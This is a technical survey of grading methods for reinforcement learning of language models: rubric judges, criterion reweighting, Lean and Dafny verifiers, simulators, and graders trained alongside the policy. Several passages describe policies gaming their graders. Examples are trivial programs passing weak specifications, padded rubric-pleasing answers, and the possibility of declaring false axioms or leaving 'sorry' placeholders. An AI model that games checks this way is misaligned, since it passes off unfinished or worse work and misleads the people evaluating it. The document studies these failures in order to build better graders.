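The method depends on the policy responding well when it can read the rubric. Even before training, the medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel when given the rubric, about twice the highest score that training with GPT-4o-mini achieved without it. These responses can therefore serve as a fixed target. If the policy learns to raise the judge's score in other ways, the responses it writes without the rubric will probably stop moving towards that target.

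Across the four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other in every run. But the training reward was highest at or near the final checkpoint, even when the panel's reward had been falling for some time. Longer responses don't seem to explain the result, because responses grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

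In the three runs with different policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's reward, while stopping at the highest training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. Those losses are small, and the gap can't be used to detect an incomplete rubric because it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric.

### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse response. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on 500 medical prompts, comparing the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b against the untrained model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

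| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong or bloated. During training, responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of "contains" criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Longer responses also made more claims, including more false ones. These are correlations, and the study didn't test whether a more balanced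 rubric would have prevented the decline.

The comparison without a rubric was not neutral either, because its instructions required the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. No doctors compared the responses. On HealthBench prompts, the panel's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and the panel preferred the untrained model in about 57% of the comparisons without a tie. The decline may have been partly specific to the first set of prompts, but the trained policy's higher rubric score still overstated its improvement.

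A better judge reduced this problem but did not remove it. The overall rating from GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points for the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 points for the one trained with gpt-oss-120b. For the science policies, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

One remedy is to add more negative criteria, but the rubric's writer then has to predict what will go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues found that the policy scored 37.2% whether or not its rubrics included model-written criteria about common mistakes. They suspect the criteria were too vague to catch the mistakes that mattered.

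*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead changes how the criteria add up. When each criterion is worth a fixed number of points, a policy can earn the easy points and skip the criterion that matters. The paper proposes grouping related criteria, so that a response earns a group's full weight only if it meets all of them. If the formula, the safe dose and the explanation formed one group, response A would earn almost nothing for its correct formula. But grouping criteria also makes reward rarer, so more of GRPO's groups of sampled responses may contain only failures early in training.

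### Reweighting criteria as the policy changes

A criterion affects a policy's training only if some responses in a group meet it and others don't. Otherwise it adds the same amount to every reward and has no effect on the advantages. In one HealthBench task, a user who takes cough syrup and drinks an energy drink every day asks whether the combination is causing jitters. The rubric gives a weight of 7 to recommending a check of the syrup's ingredients and 9 to saying when to seek medical help. If every response meets the first criterion and none meets the second, neither affects the update.

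Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, measured how common this is. They sampled responses to 1,300 prompts from two models before any rubric training. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were met by every response in the group, and another 20% to 33% were met by none. Criteria with high weights were about as likely as the others to be uninformative.

As the policy improves, a rubric can stop distinguishing between responses, even if the judge applies it correctly. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) examined groups in which every response got the same score during training, and found that this almost always happened because all the responses met every criterion.

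Tyagi and colleagues' method, POW3R, changes the rubric's weights during training. After each pass through the prompts, it calculates the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts on each criterion, which is 0.5 if 8 of 16 responses meet the criterion, 0.24 if only one does, and zero if all do. POW3R raises the weights of criteria whose verdicts vary more than the average for their category and lowers the others, within set limits. Each category, such as completeness, keeps its share of the reward, and the final evaluation uses the original weights.

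The researchers tested POW3R on HealthBench and on a set of questions about images, with three policies for each. They compared it with fixed weights and with a reward given only when a response met every required criterion. POW3R did better in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. One model judged the training responses and a larger one from the same family judged the final ones, which gives some protection against policies exploiting the training judge.

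The explanation for these gains is less clear. POW3R widened the spread of rewards within a group by 25% to 37%, but GRPO divides by that spread. In a rubric with one category, shifting weight from uninformative criteria to informative ones would leave every advantage unchanged if the informative criteria's weights all rose by the same proportion. The benefit must therefore come mostly from changing the balance between informative criteria, or between categories. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found a smaller effect in an outside test, where POW3R beat ordinary GRPO by about 0.9 points on average. That paper's own method, which uses a criterion's text to predict how difficult it is and how well it separates responses, beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points.

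Reweighting can't add a distinction that the rubric lacks. When every response meets a criterion, *RuACT* (2026) has a model write more detailed versions of it. It keeps up to three versions that some current responses meet and others don't, and these share the original criterion's weight. For instance, "Mentions side effects" might lead to a criterion about explaining which side effects need urgent care.

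Neither approach corrects the judge's mistakes. If a policy learns to fake a criterion in half of its responses, the judge's verdicts on that criterion will vary a lot, and POW3R may give the criterion more weight.

### Adding criteria as new faults appear

Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, addresses what the rubric leaves out. In one of their examples, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. Two responses both get full reward, even though one usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant detail about solubility in acid.

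At each training step, the method compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from a control policy, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. For each pair, o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. It also looks for signs that a response is gaming the rubric. After removing duplicates, the trainer adds about eight new criteria to the human-written ones and grades the responses with the longer list.

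A simple bound motivates this. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. Let $g_U$ be the policy update that true quality would give, $g_R$ the update from the rubric, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ the total weight of the missing criteria. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi(o \mid x) \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

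Each missing criterion the method finds lowers the limit on how far the update can go wrong, provided that the criterion is part of true quality and the judge applies it correctly.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the method improved on human-written rubrics alone. AlpacaEval is a benchmark on which a judge compares a model's responses with a baseline's, and its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's preference for long responses:

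| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| With added criteria, control is the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| With added criteria, control is the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Training on the fixed rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points but did not improve the length-controlled score. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence that such rubrics reward longer responses. The added criteria brought only two to three points of improvement beyond the effect of length. Some of these criteria directly addressed the bias toward longer responses, for example by requiring a response to avoid listing too many items.

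Comparing two responses also worked better than asking o3-mini to find new criteria in a single response, which gave a win rate of 48.1%. But the method depends on the model's ability to detect faults. OnlineRubrics prompts o3-mini to base each criterion on one of the two responses and not on its own knowledge, so a fault that both responses share may never enter the rubric. The experiment also paired o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a small policy. A policy more capable than o3-mini could make mistakes that o3-mini would not recognise as differences worth grading.

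## Proof assistants, compilers and simulators as graders

A judge that applies a rubric can miss a fault it doesn't understand. A proof assistant avoids this by requiring the policy to write its argument in a form that a program can check mechanically. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small program called the kernel does the final check by applying a fixed set of logical rules.

The kernel can check a proof that no person or judge could have found, even though it can't find proofs itself. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with 50 plausible choices at each. The policy has to find a sequence that works among about $10^{34}$ possibilities, but the kernel only has to check the 20 steps the policy chose.

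### From a theorem to a verdict

A short example comes from Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The theorem is that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. With a name added, it looks like this in Lean:

```lean
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement and the second is the proof term. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type, much as 7 is a value of the type "integer". This proof is a function that takes two claims and a pair of proofs, `hp` for P and `hq` for Q, and returns the pair in reverse order.

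The kernel works out the type of what the function returns. Since `hq` proves Q and `hp` proves P, the pair `⟨hq, hp⟩` has the type Q ∧ P. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the policy had written `⟨hp, hq⟩`, the kernel would have rejected it, because that pair has the type P ∧ Q. The check doesn't depend on what P and Q mean.

People usually write long proofs with tactics, which are programs that build the term for them. Here, `intro P Q h; simp [h]` would work. A tactic can be complicated or even have a bug without making the result unsafe, because the kernel still checks the term that the tactic builds.

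The kernel could also have a bug, which is a good reason to keep it small. Lean's standard library relies on three axioms, but users can declare more, and a policy that declared a contradiction as an axiom could prove anything. Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`, so the grader has to reject any proof that still contains it. The software around the kernel must insert the policy's proof without letting the proof change the theorem. Developers should run any checker where the policy can't alter its code, its inputs or the verdict it records.

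### How AlphaProof learned from the kernel

Hubert and colleagues used Lean to train AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system. Its policy is a network with 3 billion parameters that takes the current state of a proof as input and outputs suggested tactics and an estimate of how much work remains. Before starting reinforcement learning, they trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 examples of tactics from human-written proofs.

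1. A Gemini model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements.
2. For each attempt, the system chose a statement and decided at random whether to try to prove or disprove it.
3. A tree search tried tactics that the network suggested. Lean ran each one and returned the new proof state.
4. The attempt ended when Lean confirmed a complete proof or disproof, or when time ran out.
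5. The network trained on the successful attempts and guided the next round of searches.

Each tactic earned a reward of −1, which favoured short proofs. When a tactic split a theorem into parts, the return counted only the part with the longest proof. If the parts needed 3 and 7 more tactics, the return from that point was −7, compared with −5 if they needed 5 each. This encouraged the policy to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

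This stage used about 80,000 days of computing on TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. Success on held-out problems improved consistently, without the peak and decline that Gao and colleagues saw in policies trained against a reward model. The final policy also needed much less search to find a proof.

For the hardest problems, the system generated variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those before trying again. The table shows how the share of problems solved grew with the computing time spent on each:

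| Average computing per problem | miniF2F (high school) | Past International Mathematical Olympiads | PutnamBench (undergraduate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The kernel was the same throughout, so the policy improved without a better grader. But a kernel can only confirm proofs that the policy finds. Even with the largest budget, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the past Olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with 75.7% in number theory. Training on variants probably helps because the policy can succeed on an easier version when every attempt at the original fails.

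AlphaProof also attempted the five non-geometry problems of the 2024 Olympiad. Four of them required contestants to find an answer as well as prove it, and the formal statement has to include that answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore generated hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five problems, including one that only five contestants solved, after two to three days of computing on each. A separate system solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

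### Formal proving in 2026

Other systems soon went further. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* reports that by May 2026, Harmonic's Aristotle had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad and proved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench.

Some newer models find an argument first and formalise it afterwards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that an internal version of its Astra model had obtained on open problems. People used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for each. In September, OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and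 another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

In this arrangement, the kernel can confirm a result without having guided the search for it. A developer could also use the kernel's output as a reward, but the policy would then have to formalise ideas as well as generate them.

### When the proof is valid but the statement is wrong

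A proof assistant's kernel checks that a proof matches a formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that statement means the same thing as the original problem.

The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that for every number N there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime. Suppose a translator writes "there is an N" instead of "for every N". The policy can then choose N = 0 and p = 3, which completes the proof because 3 and 5 are both prime. The kernel would be right to accept this proof, but it shows only that at least one pair of twin primes exists.

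Translation can be slow even for experts. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a result in advanced mathematics, a team of mathematicians took a month to translate just the statement of one key theorem into Lean, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*.

Automatic translation is much faster but less reliable. DAIR.AI's summary of the AlphaProof paper, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the system's first translation of representative Olympiad problems succeeded 60% of the time. The rate was 81.3% in algebra and 76.9% in number theory, so it must have been well below 60% on the other problems.

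A translator that fails this often can still produce useful training problems, because the policy can practise proving a mistranslated statement if it is true or disproving it if it is false. Hubert and colleagues therefore kept such statements in the training set. The reward stays accurate, although the policy may learn less from time spent on strange or trivial statements. However, a wrong translation invalidates a claim that a system has solved a particular problem, so experts translated the 2024 Olympiad problems by hand.

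The formal proof may also differ from the proof that people read. A Cambridge-led study of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch would do little harm if the kernel's check were used only as a training reward, since the reward would still have gone to a valid proof. It matters more to a mathematician studying the paper, because the kernel has not checked the paper's argument.

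### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it has formalised many of the proofs in Lean and will add more. The release puts the formalised share at about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

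OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. Mint explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems including faulty proofs, statements and citations. According to Infobae, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about serious errors in the proofs that Lean has not checked.

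If about 3,600 of the 4,000 attempts failed, a reviewer who wrongly accepted 1% of them would let through 36 false results. Requiring a Lean proof would remove most of these, as long as the formal statements were right.

Formal checking also leaves out much of what mathematicians want from a paper. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, Infobae reports, and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Rewarding a policy only for proofs the kernel accepts doesn't train it to write for human readers. Grading a proof written in ordinary language, including its clarity, requires a judge.

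### What a compiler, a type checker and a verifier guarantee

Different kinds of program checker guarantee very different things. A compiler translates source code into a form a computer can run and rejects text that breaks the language's grammar. A type checker, usually part of the compiler, rejects operations on the wrong kind of value, such as storing a word where the program needs a number. A program verifier tries to prove that the program meets a written specification on every allowed input.

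Suppose the task is to compute the absolute value of an integer `x`. The specification requires the result `y` to be at least zero and equal to either `x` or `-x`. Some attempts in Dafny would fare as follows:

| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| `y := x + ;` | Compiler rejects the incomplete expression |
| `y := "three";` | Type checker rejects the text value |
| `y := x;` | Builds, but the verifier rejects it because `x` could be −3 |
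| `y := 0;` | Builds, but the verifier rejects it because `x` could be 3 |
| `if x < 0 { y := -x; } else { y := x; }` | Builds and verifies |

A successful build therefore says very little about whether the program does its job. Verification covers every input, which hidden tests can't.

Dafny's guarantee still depends on the specification. If the specification required only that `y` be at least zero, `y := 0` would pass. Dafny also relies on automated solvers for routine logic, so a developer has to trust more software than with Lean's kernel. A solver can run out of time on a correct program, which gives the policy a false negative.

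### High rewards from weak specifications

In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 Dafny programming tasks. A program earned 1 if it built and verified, 0.1 if it built but didn't verify, and 0 otherwise. Programs that changed the specification or switched off verification also earned 0. On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 after 430 steps.

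Credit for merely building can't explain most of this rise. Even if every other program had built, an average of 0.581 would require at least 53% to verify:

$$v + 0.1(1-v) = 0.581 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \approx 0.53$$

Tan nevertheless did not treat the higher reward as proof that the model had become better at writing verified programs. He looked at the model's output on five held-out tasks at each checkpoint and found that some specifications were too easy to satisfy. The specification for a task called Cowbell Packing required only that the result be at least zero. The model's whole program was `result := 0;`, which verified but did not solve the problem.

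In another task, about the area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model's program just called it. The result is correct, so a user might be happy with the program, but the model did not have to work anything out. The model's outputs also became shorter and more alike during training.

Five tasks are too few to show how much of the gain came from these shortcuts, but a second run gives a better idea. For this run, Tan filtered the tasks by having Claude Opus 4.5 rate how difficult each one was, how faithful its specification was and how much of the solution the specification revealed. Of the 677 tasks from the original source, 196 passed. Adding tasks from other sources brought the total to 1,149, which Tan split into 919 for training and 230 for testing. This time the held-out reward rose only from 0.003 to 0.247 by step 120, then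 fell to 0.097.

The filter removed easy tasks as well as faulty ones, and the second run used a different output format, so the lower reward doesn't measure the effect of weak specifications alone. The filter also relied on a language model's judgement to choose the tasks.

Tan got better results by letting the policy use Dafny's error messages. A model with 30 billion parameters could make up to four attempts at each task, and each extra attempt multiplied the reward for success by 0.75. The share of held-out tasks it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to a peak of 32.5% and ended at 31.1%. This suggests that a policy can learn from a program verifier on harder, cleaner tasks, though the test allowed more attempts and used a larger model than before.

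### Simulators and the real world

A simulator calculates what would happen if someone carried out the policy's proposal. It follows fixed rules, but those rules are a model of the world and may be wrong. If a simulated floor has too much grip, training will favour a robot gait that depends on the extra grip, and the real robot will slip.

Fidelity is how closely the simulator matches reality, and training depends on its fidelity in the situations that the policy reaches. A simulator may predict ordinary walking well but be inaccurate when a foot strikes the ground at an odd angle. If the error makes the robot move faster, a policy that earns reward for speed will learn to strike the ground that way.

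In 2019, OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to turn a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand. The engineers couldn't model the hand and cube exactly, so they varied properties such as friction and the cube's size, and widened the range as the policy improved. A policy that depended on one wrong value for friction would have failed in most of these simulations. The real hand solved easier scrambles in about 60% of attempts and the hardest ones in about 20%. Varying the simulator can let a policy work on a real robot, though not necessarily reliably, and it can't correct a mistake that every version shares.

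Measurement noise is a separate problem that can affect even a grader that uses no simulation. Suppose a developer times 1,000 equally fast programs once each, and random variation has a standard deviation of 2%. The best result will look about 6.5% faster than average. Timing each program 16 times and taking the mean reduces this apparent advantage to about 1.6%. Timing the winner again and using only the new measurements removes it almost entirely.

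Google's AlphaEvolve, which worked on problems such as hexagon packing, was also used to improve how Google assigns jobs to computers in its data centres. The team scored candidate rules in a simulator that used records of past workloads. Google then put the best rule into use and found, from measurements on the real machines, that it recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average.

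The second measurement mattered because future workloads might have differed from past ones. AlphaEvolve selects programs without updating a policy's parameters, but a reinforcement learning run against the same simulator would need the same check.

### An exact verifier with the wrong reward

A grader can measure every fact correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour if the developer combines those measurements badly. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task where a program could calculate every correct answer.

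The task was to explain why a security system had allowed or blocked a request, such as sending a file to an outside address. Each request had ten features, and a fixed set of rules determined the decision. A correct explanation had to name enough features to guarantee the decision, but none that it could leave out. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so the verifier could check them all. The model couldn't see the rules, but it had up to 30 turns to ask what would happen to a modified request or whether a set of features was sufficient.

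The first reward gave points for several properties of the answer:

| Property | First reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an answer | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Answers without being forced to | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Includes the relevant features (recall) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Avoids irrelevant features (precision) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Is sufficient | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Is exactly right | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Each feature beyond the smallest correct answer | none | −0.05 |

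Both versions also deducted a small amount for each modified request the model tried. During 25 training steps with the first reward, the verifier made no mistakes, but the share of exactly right answers fell from 58% to 33% while the average reward rose by 0.012. The number of unnecessary features per answer grew from 0.5 to 2.

A simplified choice shows why the model might add unnecessary features. Suppose it knows that one feature belongs in the answer but is unsure about a second. Under the first reward, and ignoring the cost of queries, an exactly right answer earns 1. Including the second feature when it isn't needed earns 0.725, while leaving it out when it is needed earns only 0.425. If $q$ is the probability that the feature is needed, including it pays off when

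$$q + 0.725(1-q) > 0.425q + (1-q)$$

which is true for any $q$ above about 0.32. A model that wanted to be exactly right as often as possible would include the feature only when $q$ was above 0.5. The revised reward moves the break-even point close to that value.

Arunkumar and colleagues then trained the model with the revised reward. On the 24 requests used to monitor training, the share of exactly right answers rose from 63% to 83%. On 64 held-out requests, it rose only from 53% to 56%, a difference well within chance. The model had stopped trying modified requests and spent all 30 turns checking whether sets of features were sufficient. A simple algorithm can find a correct answer with ten such checks, by removing one feature at a time and putting it back only if the rest are not sufficient.

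A second run with the same reward, starting from a separately trained copy of the model, ended with 6% of its held-out answers exactly right. Its reward also fell, so this was a training failure, not reward hacking. Both runs trained a 4-billion-parameter model for only 25 steps, which is too little training to show that such a model couldn't learn the task from an exact reward.

The model could learn much of the procedure from examples. After supervised training on 2,000 demonstrations of the ten-check algorithm, a copy of the same base model got 92% of the held-out requests exactly right, but only 48% under other sets of rules. Arunkumar and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning starting from this trained copy. All the sampled answers in each group earned the same reward, so the exact verifier provided no learning signal.

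## Training the grader alongside the policy

A frozen grader falls behind because the policy keeps producing outputs unlike those the grader learned from. A developer can respond by training the grader too, in a loop:

1. Sample outputs from the current policy.
2. Label them, for example as correct or incorrect.
3. Update the grader on the labelled outputs, usually mixed with older ones so that it doesn't forget them.
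4. Resume training the policy against the updated grader.

Only the labels can add new information about quality. Sampling shows what the policy now writes but not which outputs are good, and the last two steps pass on whatever the labels contain. If the old grader supplies the labels, they will include its mistakes, and the retrained grader will learn to repeat them. Rewriting a rubric during training has a similar limit, because it changes the judge's criteria without improving its ability to detect whether an output meets them.

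Sampling does help to direct the labelling. In the toy model with persuasive wrong outputs, such outputs are 0.1% of the total at the start, so an expert who labels 100 outputs has less than a 10% chance of seeing one. By $t = 60$, training has raised their share to 3.9% and the expert's chance to 98%. The grader's weakness is then easy to find, while accuracy is still about 96%.

### New labels from people

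Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this loop in an early paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They collected human comparisons of an agent's behaviour throughout training. When they collected comparisons only at the beginning, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies.

Meta did the same for Llama 2 on a much larger scale, collecting more than a million comparisons. People compared outputs from the latest chat models every week, and the team used the new comparisons to retrain its reward models.

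People supplied the new information in both projects, so the method works only while people can tell which output is better. Their judgments get slower and less reliable as the outputs get harder to evaluate, so more recent methods get many of their labels from models.

### DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write proofs in ordinary language, which a proof assistant can't check. Their verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It lists any flaws and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fatally flawed.

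The first labels came from people. The DeepSeek team collected 17,503 contest problems, had an existing model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a random sample. The main text doesn't give the number of labels. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier earns

$$1 - |s' - s|$$

as long as its answer is in the right format.

This reward depends only on the score, so the verifier could learn to give a flawed proof the right score but cite flaws that don't exist. To prevent that, the experts also rated the verifier's written criticisms. The team used these ratings to train a "meta-verifier", which checks whether the cited flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score of 0 with an invented reason could receive no reward.

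The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores were as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier that gave those ratings was also part of the reward, so some of the rise may come from criticisms that get higher ratings without being better.

### Rewarding the policy for admitting flaws

When the team asked the policy to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

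$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ depends on how close the policy's own score is to the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. The most the policy can earn is:

| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

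A policy that can't find a valid proof earns more reward if it admits this, and more still if it fixes the flaw before it answers. However, the formula depends on the verifier's score being correct. If the verifier wrongly gives a fatally flawed proof a score of 1, a policy that calls the proof perfect can earn 1.00, while one that correctly scores it 0 earns only 0.76.

### Labelling harder proofs with more checking

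As the policy improved, its mistakes became subtler and took experts longer to find. Shao and colleagues first had the verifier check each proof several times and showed its criticisms to the experts. They then automated the experts' part as well:

1. The verifier checks a proof many times, independently.
2. The meta-verifier examines each criticism several times, and a majority vote decides whether it is valid.
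3. If enough of the checks that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no check found a valid flaw, the label is 1.
5. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

The new information here comes from extra computation. If the verifier detects a certain flaw in one attempt out of five, then at least one of sixteen independent attempts would detect it about 97% of the time. Training on the resulting labels can help the verifier detect in a single attempt flaws that previously took many attempts to find.

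Repeated checking also multiplies false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of flagging a correct proof, 16 checks would flag 56% of correct proofs at least once. The meta-verifier has to filter out these false alarms, which depends on flaws being easier to confirm than to find.

More attempts can't help if the verifier never detects a flaw. The flawed proof then gets a label of 1, and training teaches the verifier to accept similar proofs. Automatic labels replaced all human labels in the last two rounds of training. The team says the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks, but gives no agreement rate in the main text.

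Experts marked the most important of the final results. With a long search for each problem, the model solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. The fully solved problems passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its proofs. This is good evidence that its judgement was still useful after training, though it comes from only 24 problems.

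The model also outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier contest problems. But its own final verifier graded those proofs, so the comparison wouldn't reveal any weakness in the verifier that the policy had learned to exploit. The paper doesn't compare its results with those from training against a frozen verifier, so it doesn't show how much updating the verifier contributed.

### Freezing the verifier or updating it

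Two studies from 2026 did make that comparison, in training without human labels or answer keys. Both build on test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in which the policy answers a question many times and the trainer treats the most common answer as correct. Agreement between attempts is some evidence that an answer is right, because random mistakes tend to produce different wrong answers.

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used one model as both policy and verifier. When at least 60% of its answers to a question agreed, the trainer used the majority answer to train both roles. When fewer than 40% agreed, the verifier checked up to five of the most common answers, eight times each. The trainer then used the most common answer that passed more than half of its checks, or skipped the question if none did. When agreement was between these thresholds, the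 trainer used the majority answer without checks.

In a run with a frozen verifier, its error rate rose above 35% as the policy improved. When the verifier was updated together with the policy, its error rate fell to what the paper calls a "negligible level". On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy solved 18.2% of problems when trained with joint updates and 9.8% when trained with a frozen verifier. The share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts was 47.0% with joint updates and 28.8% without.

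The verifier's figures are less clear. The paper reports negligible error, but also a false positive ratio of about 0.6 under its final reward, which penalises false positives more than false negatives. These figures are hard to reconcile unless they use different denominators. For instance, a verifier that accepts 60% of wrong answers can have a low overall error rate if few of the answers it checks are wrong. The policy's results are better evidence because the benchmarks have reference answers.

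Training with an answer key still produced better policies. The 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 31.3% across six benchmarks before training, 42.5% after training with this method and 45.6% after training with an answer key. The 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 31.1%, 44.4% and 50.6%. The model's own labels gave about 78% of the answer key's improvement for the smaller policy and 68% for the larger one.

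### Majority answers as labels

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains why majority answers aren't enough on their own. TTRL rewards agreement, so the policy's answers become more alike, including on questions where the majority is wrong. In a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share of correct rewards fell from almost 95% to about 80%, while the share of correct labels stayed at around 70%.

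CoVerRL adds a verifier, which is the same model as the policy in another role. The policy writes 32 solutions to each question, and the verifier reads up to eight that reach the majority answer. The trainer keeps the question only if the verifier approves more than half of them. The trainer labels those solutions as correct and a solution with the least common answer as incorrect, then trains the verifier on equal numbers of each.

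Because most majority answers are right, a verifier trained on them can learn what sound reasoning looks like and use this to reject the majority answer when it is wrong. The student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments similarly learned to avoid some of their supervisors' mistakes. The method will probably fail on wrong solutions that look just like right ones.

During training, the verifier went from catching about 22% of wrong solutions to nearly 50%, while it rejected about 5% of correct ones throughout. $J$ therefore rose from about 0.17 to 0.45. The share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88%, partly because the trainer dropped questions that failed the check.

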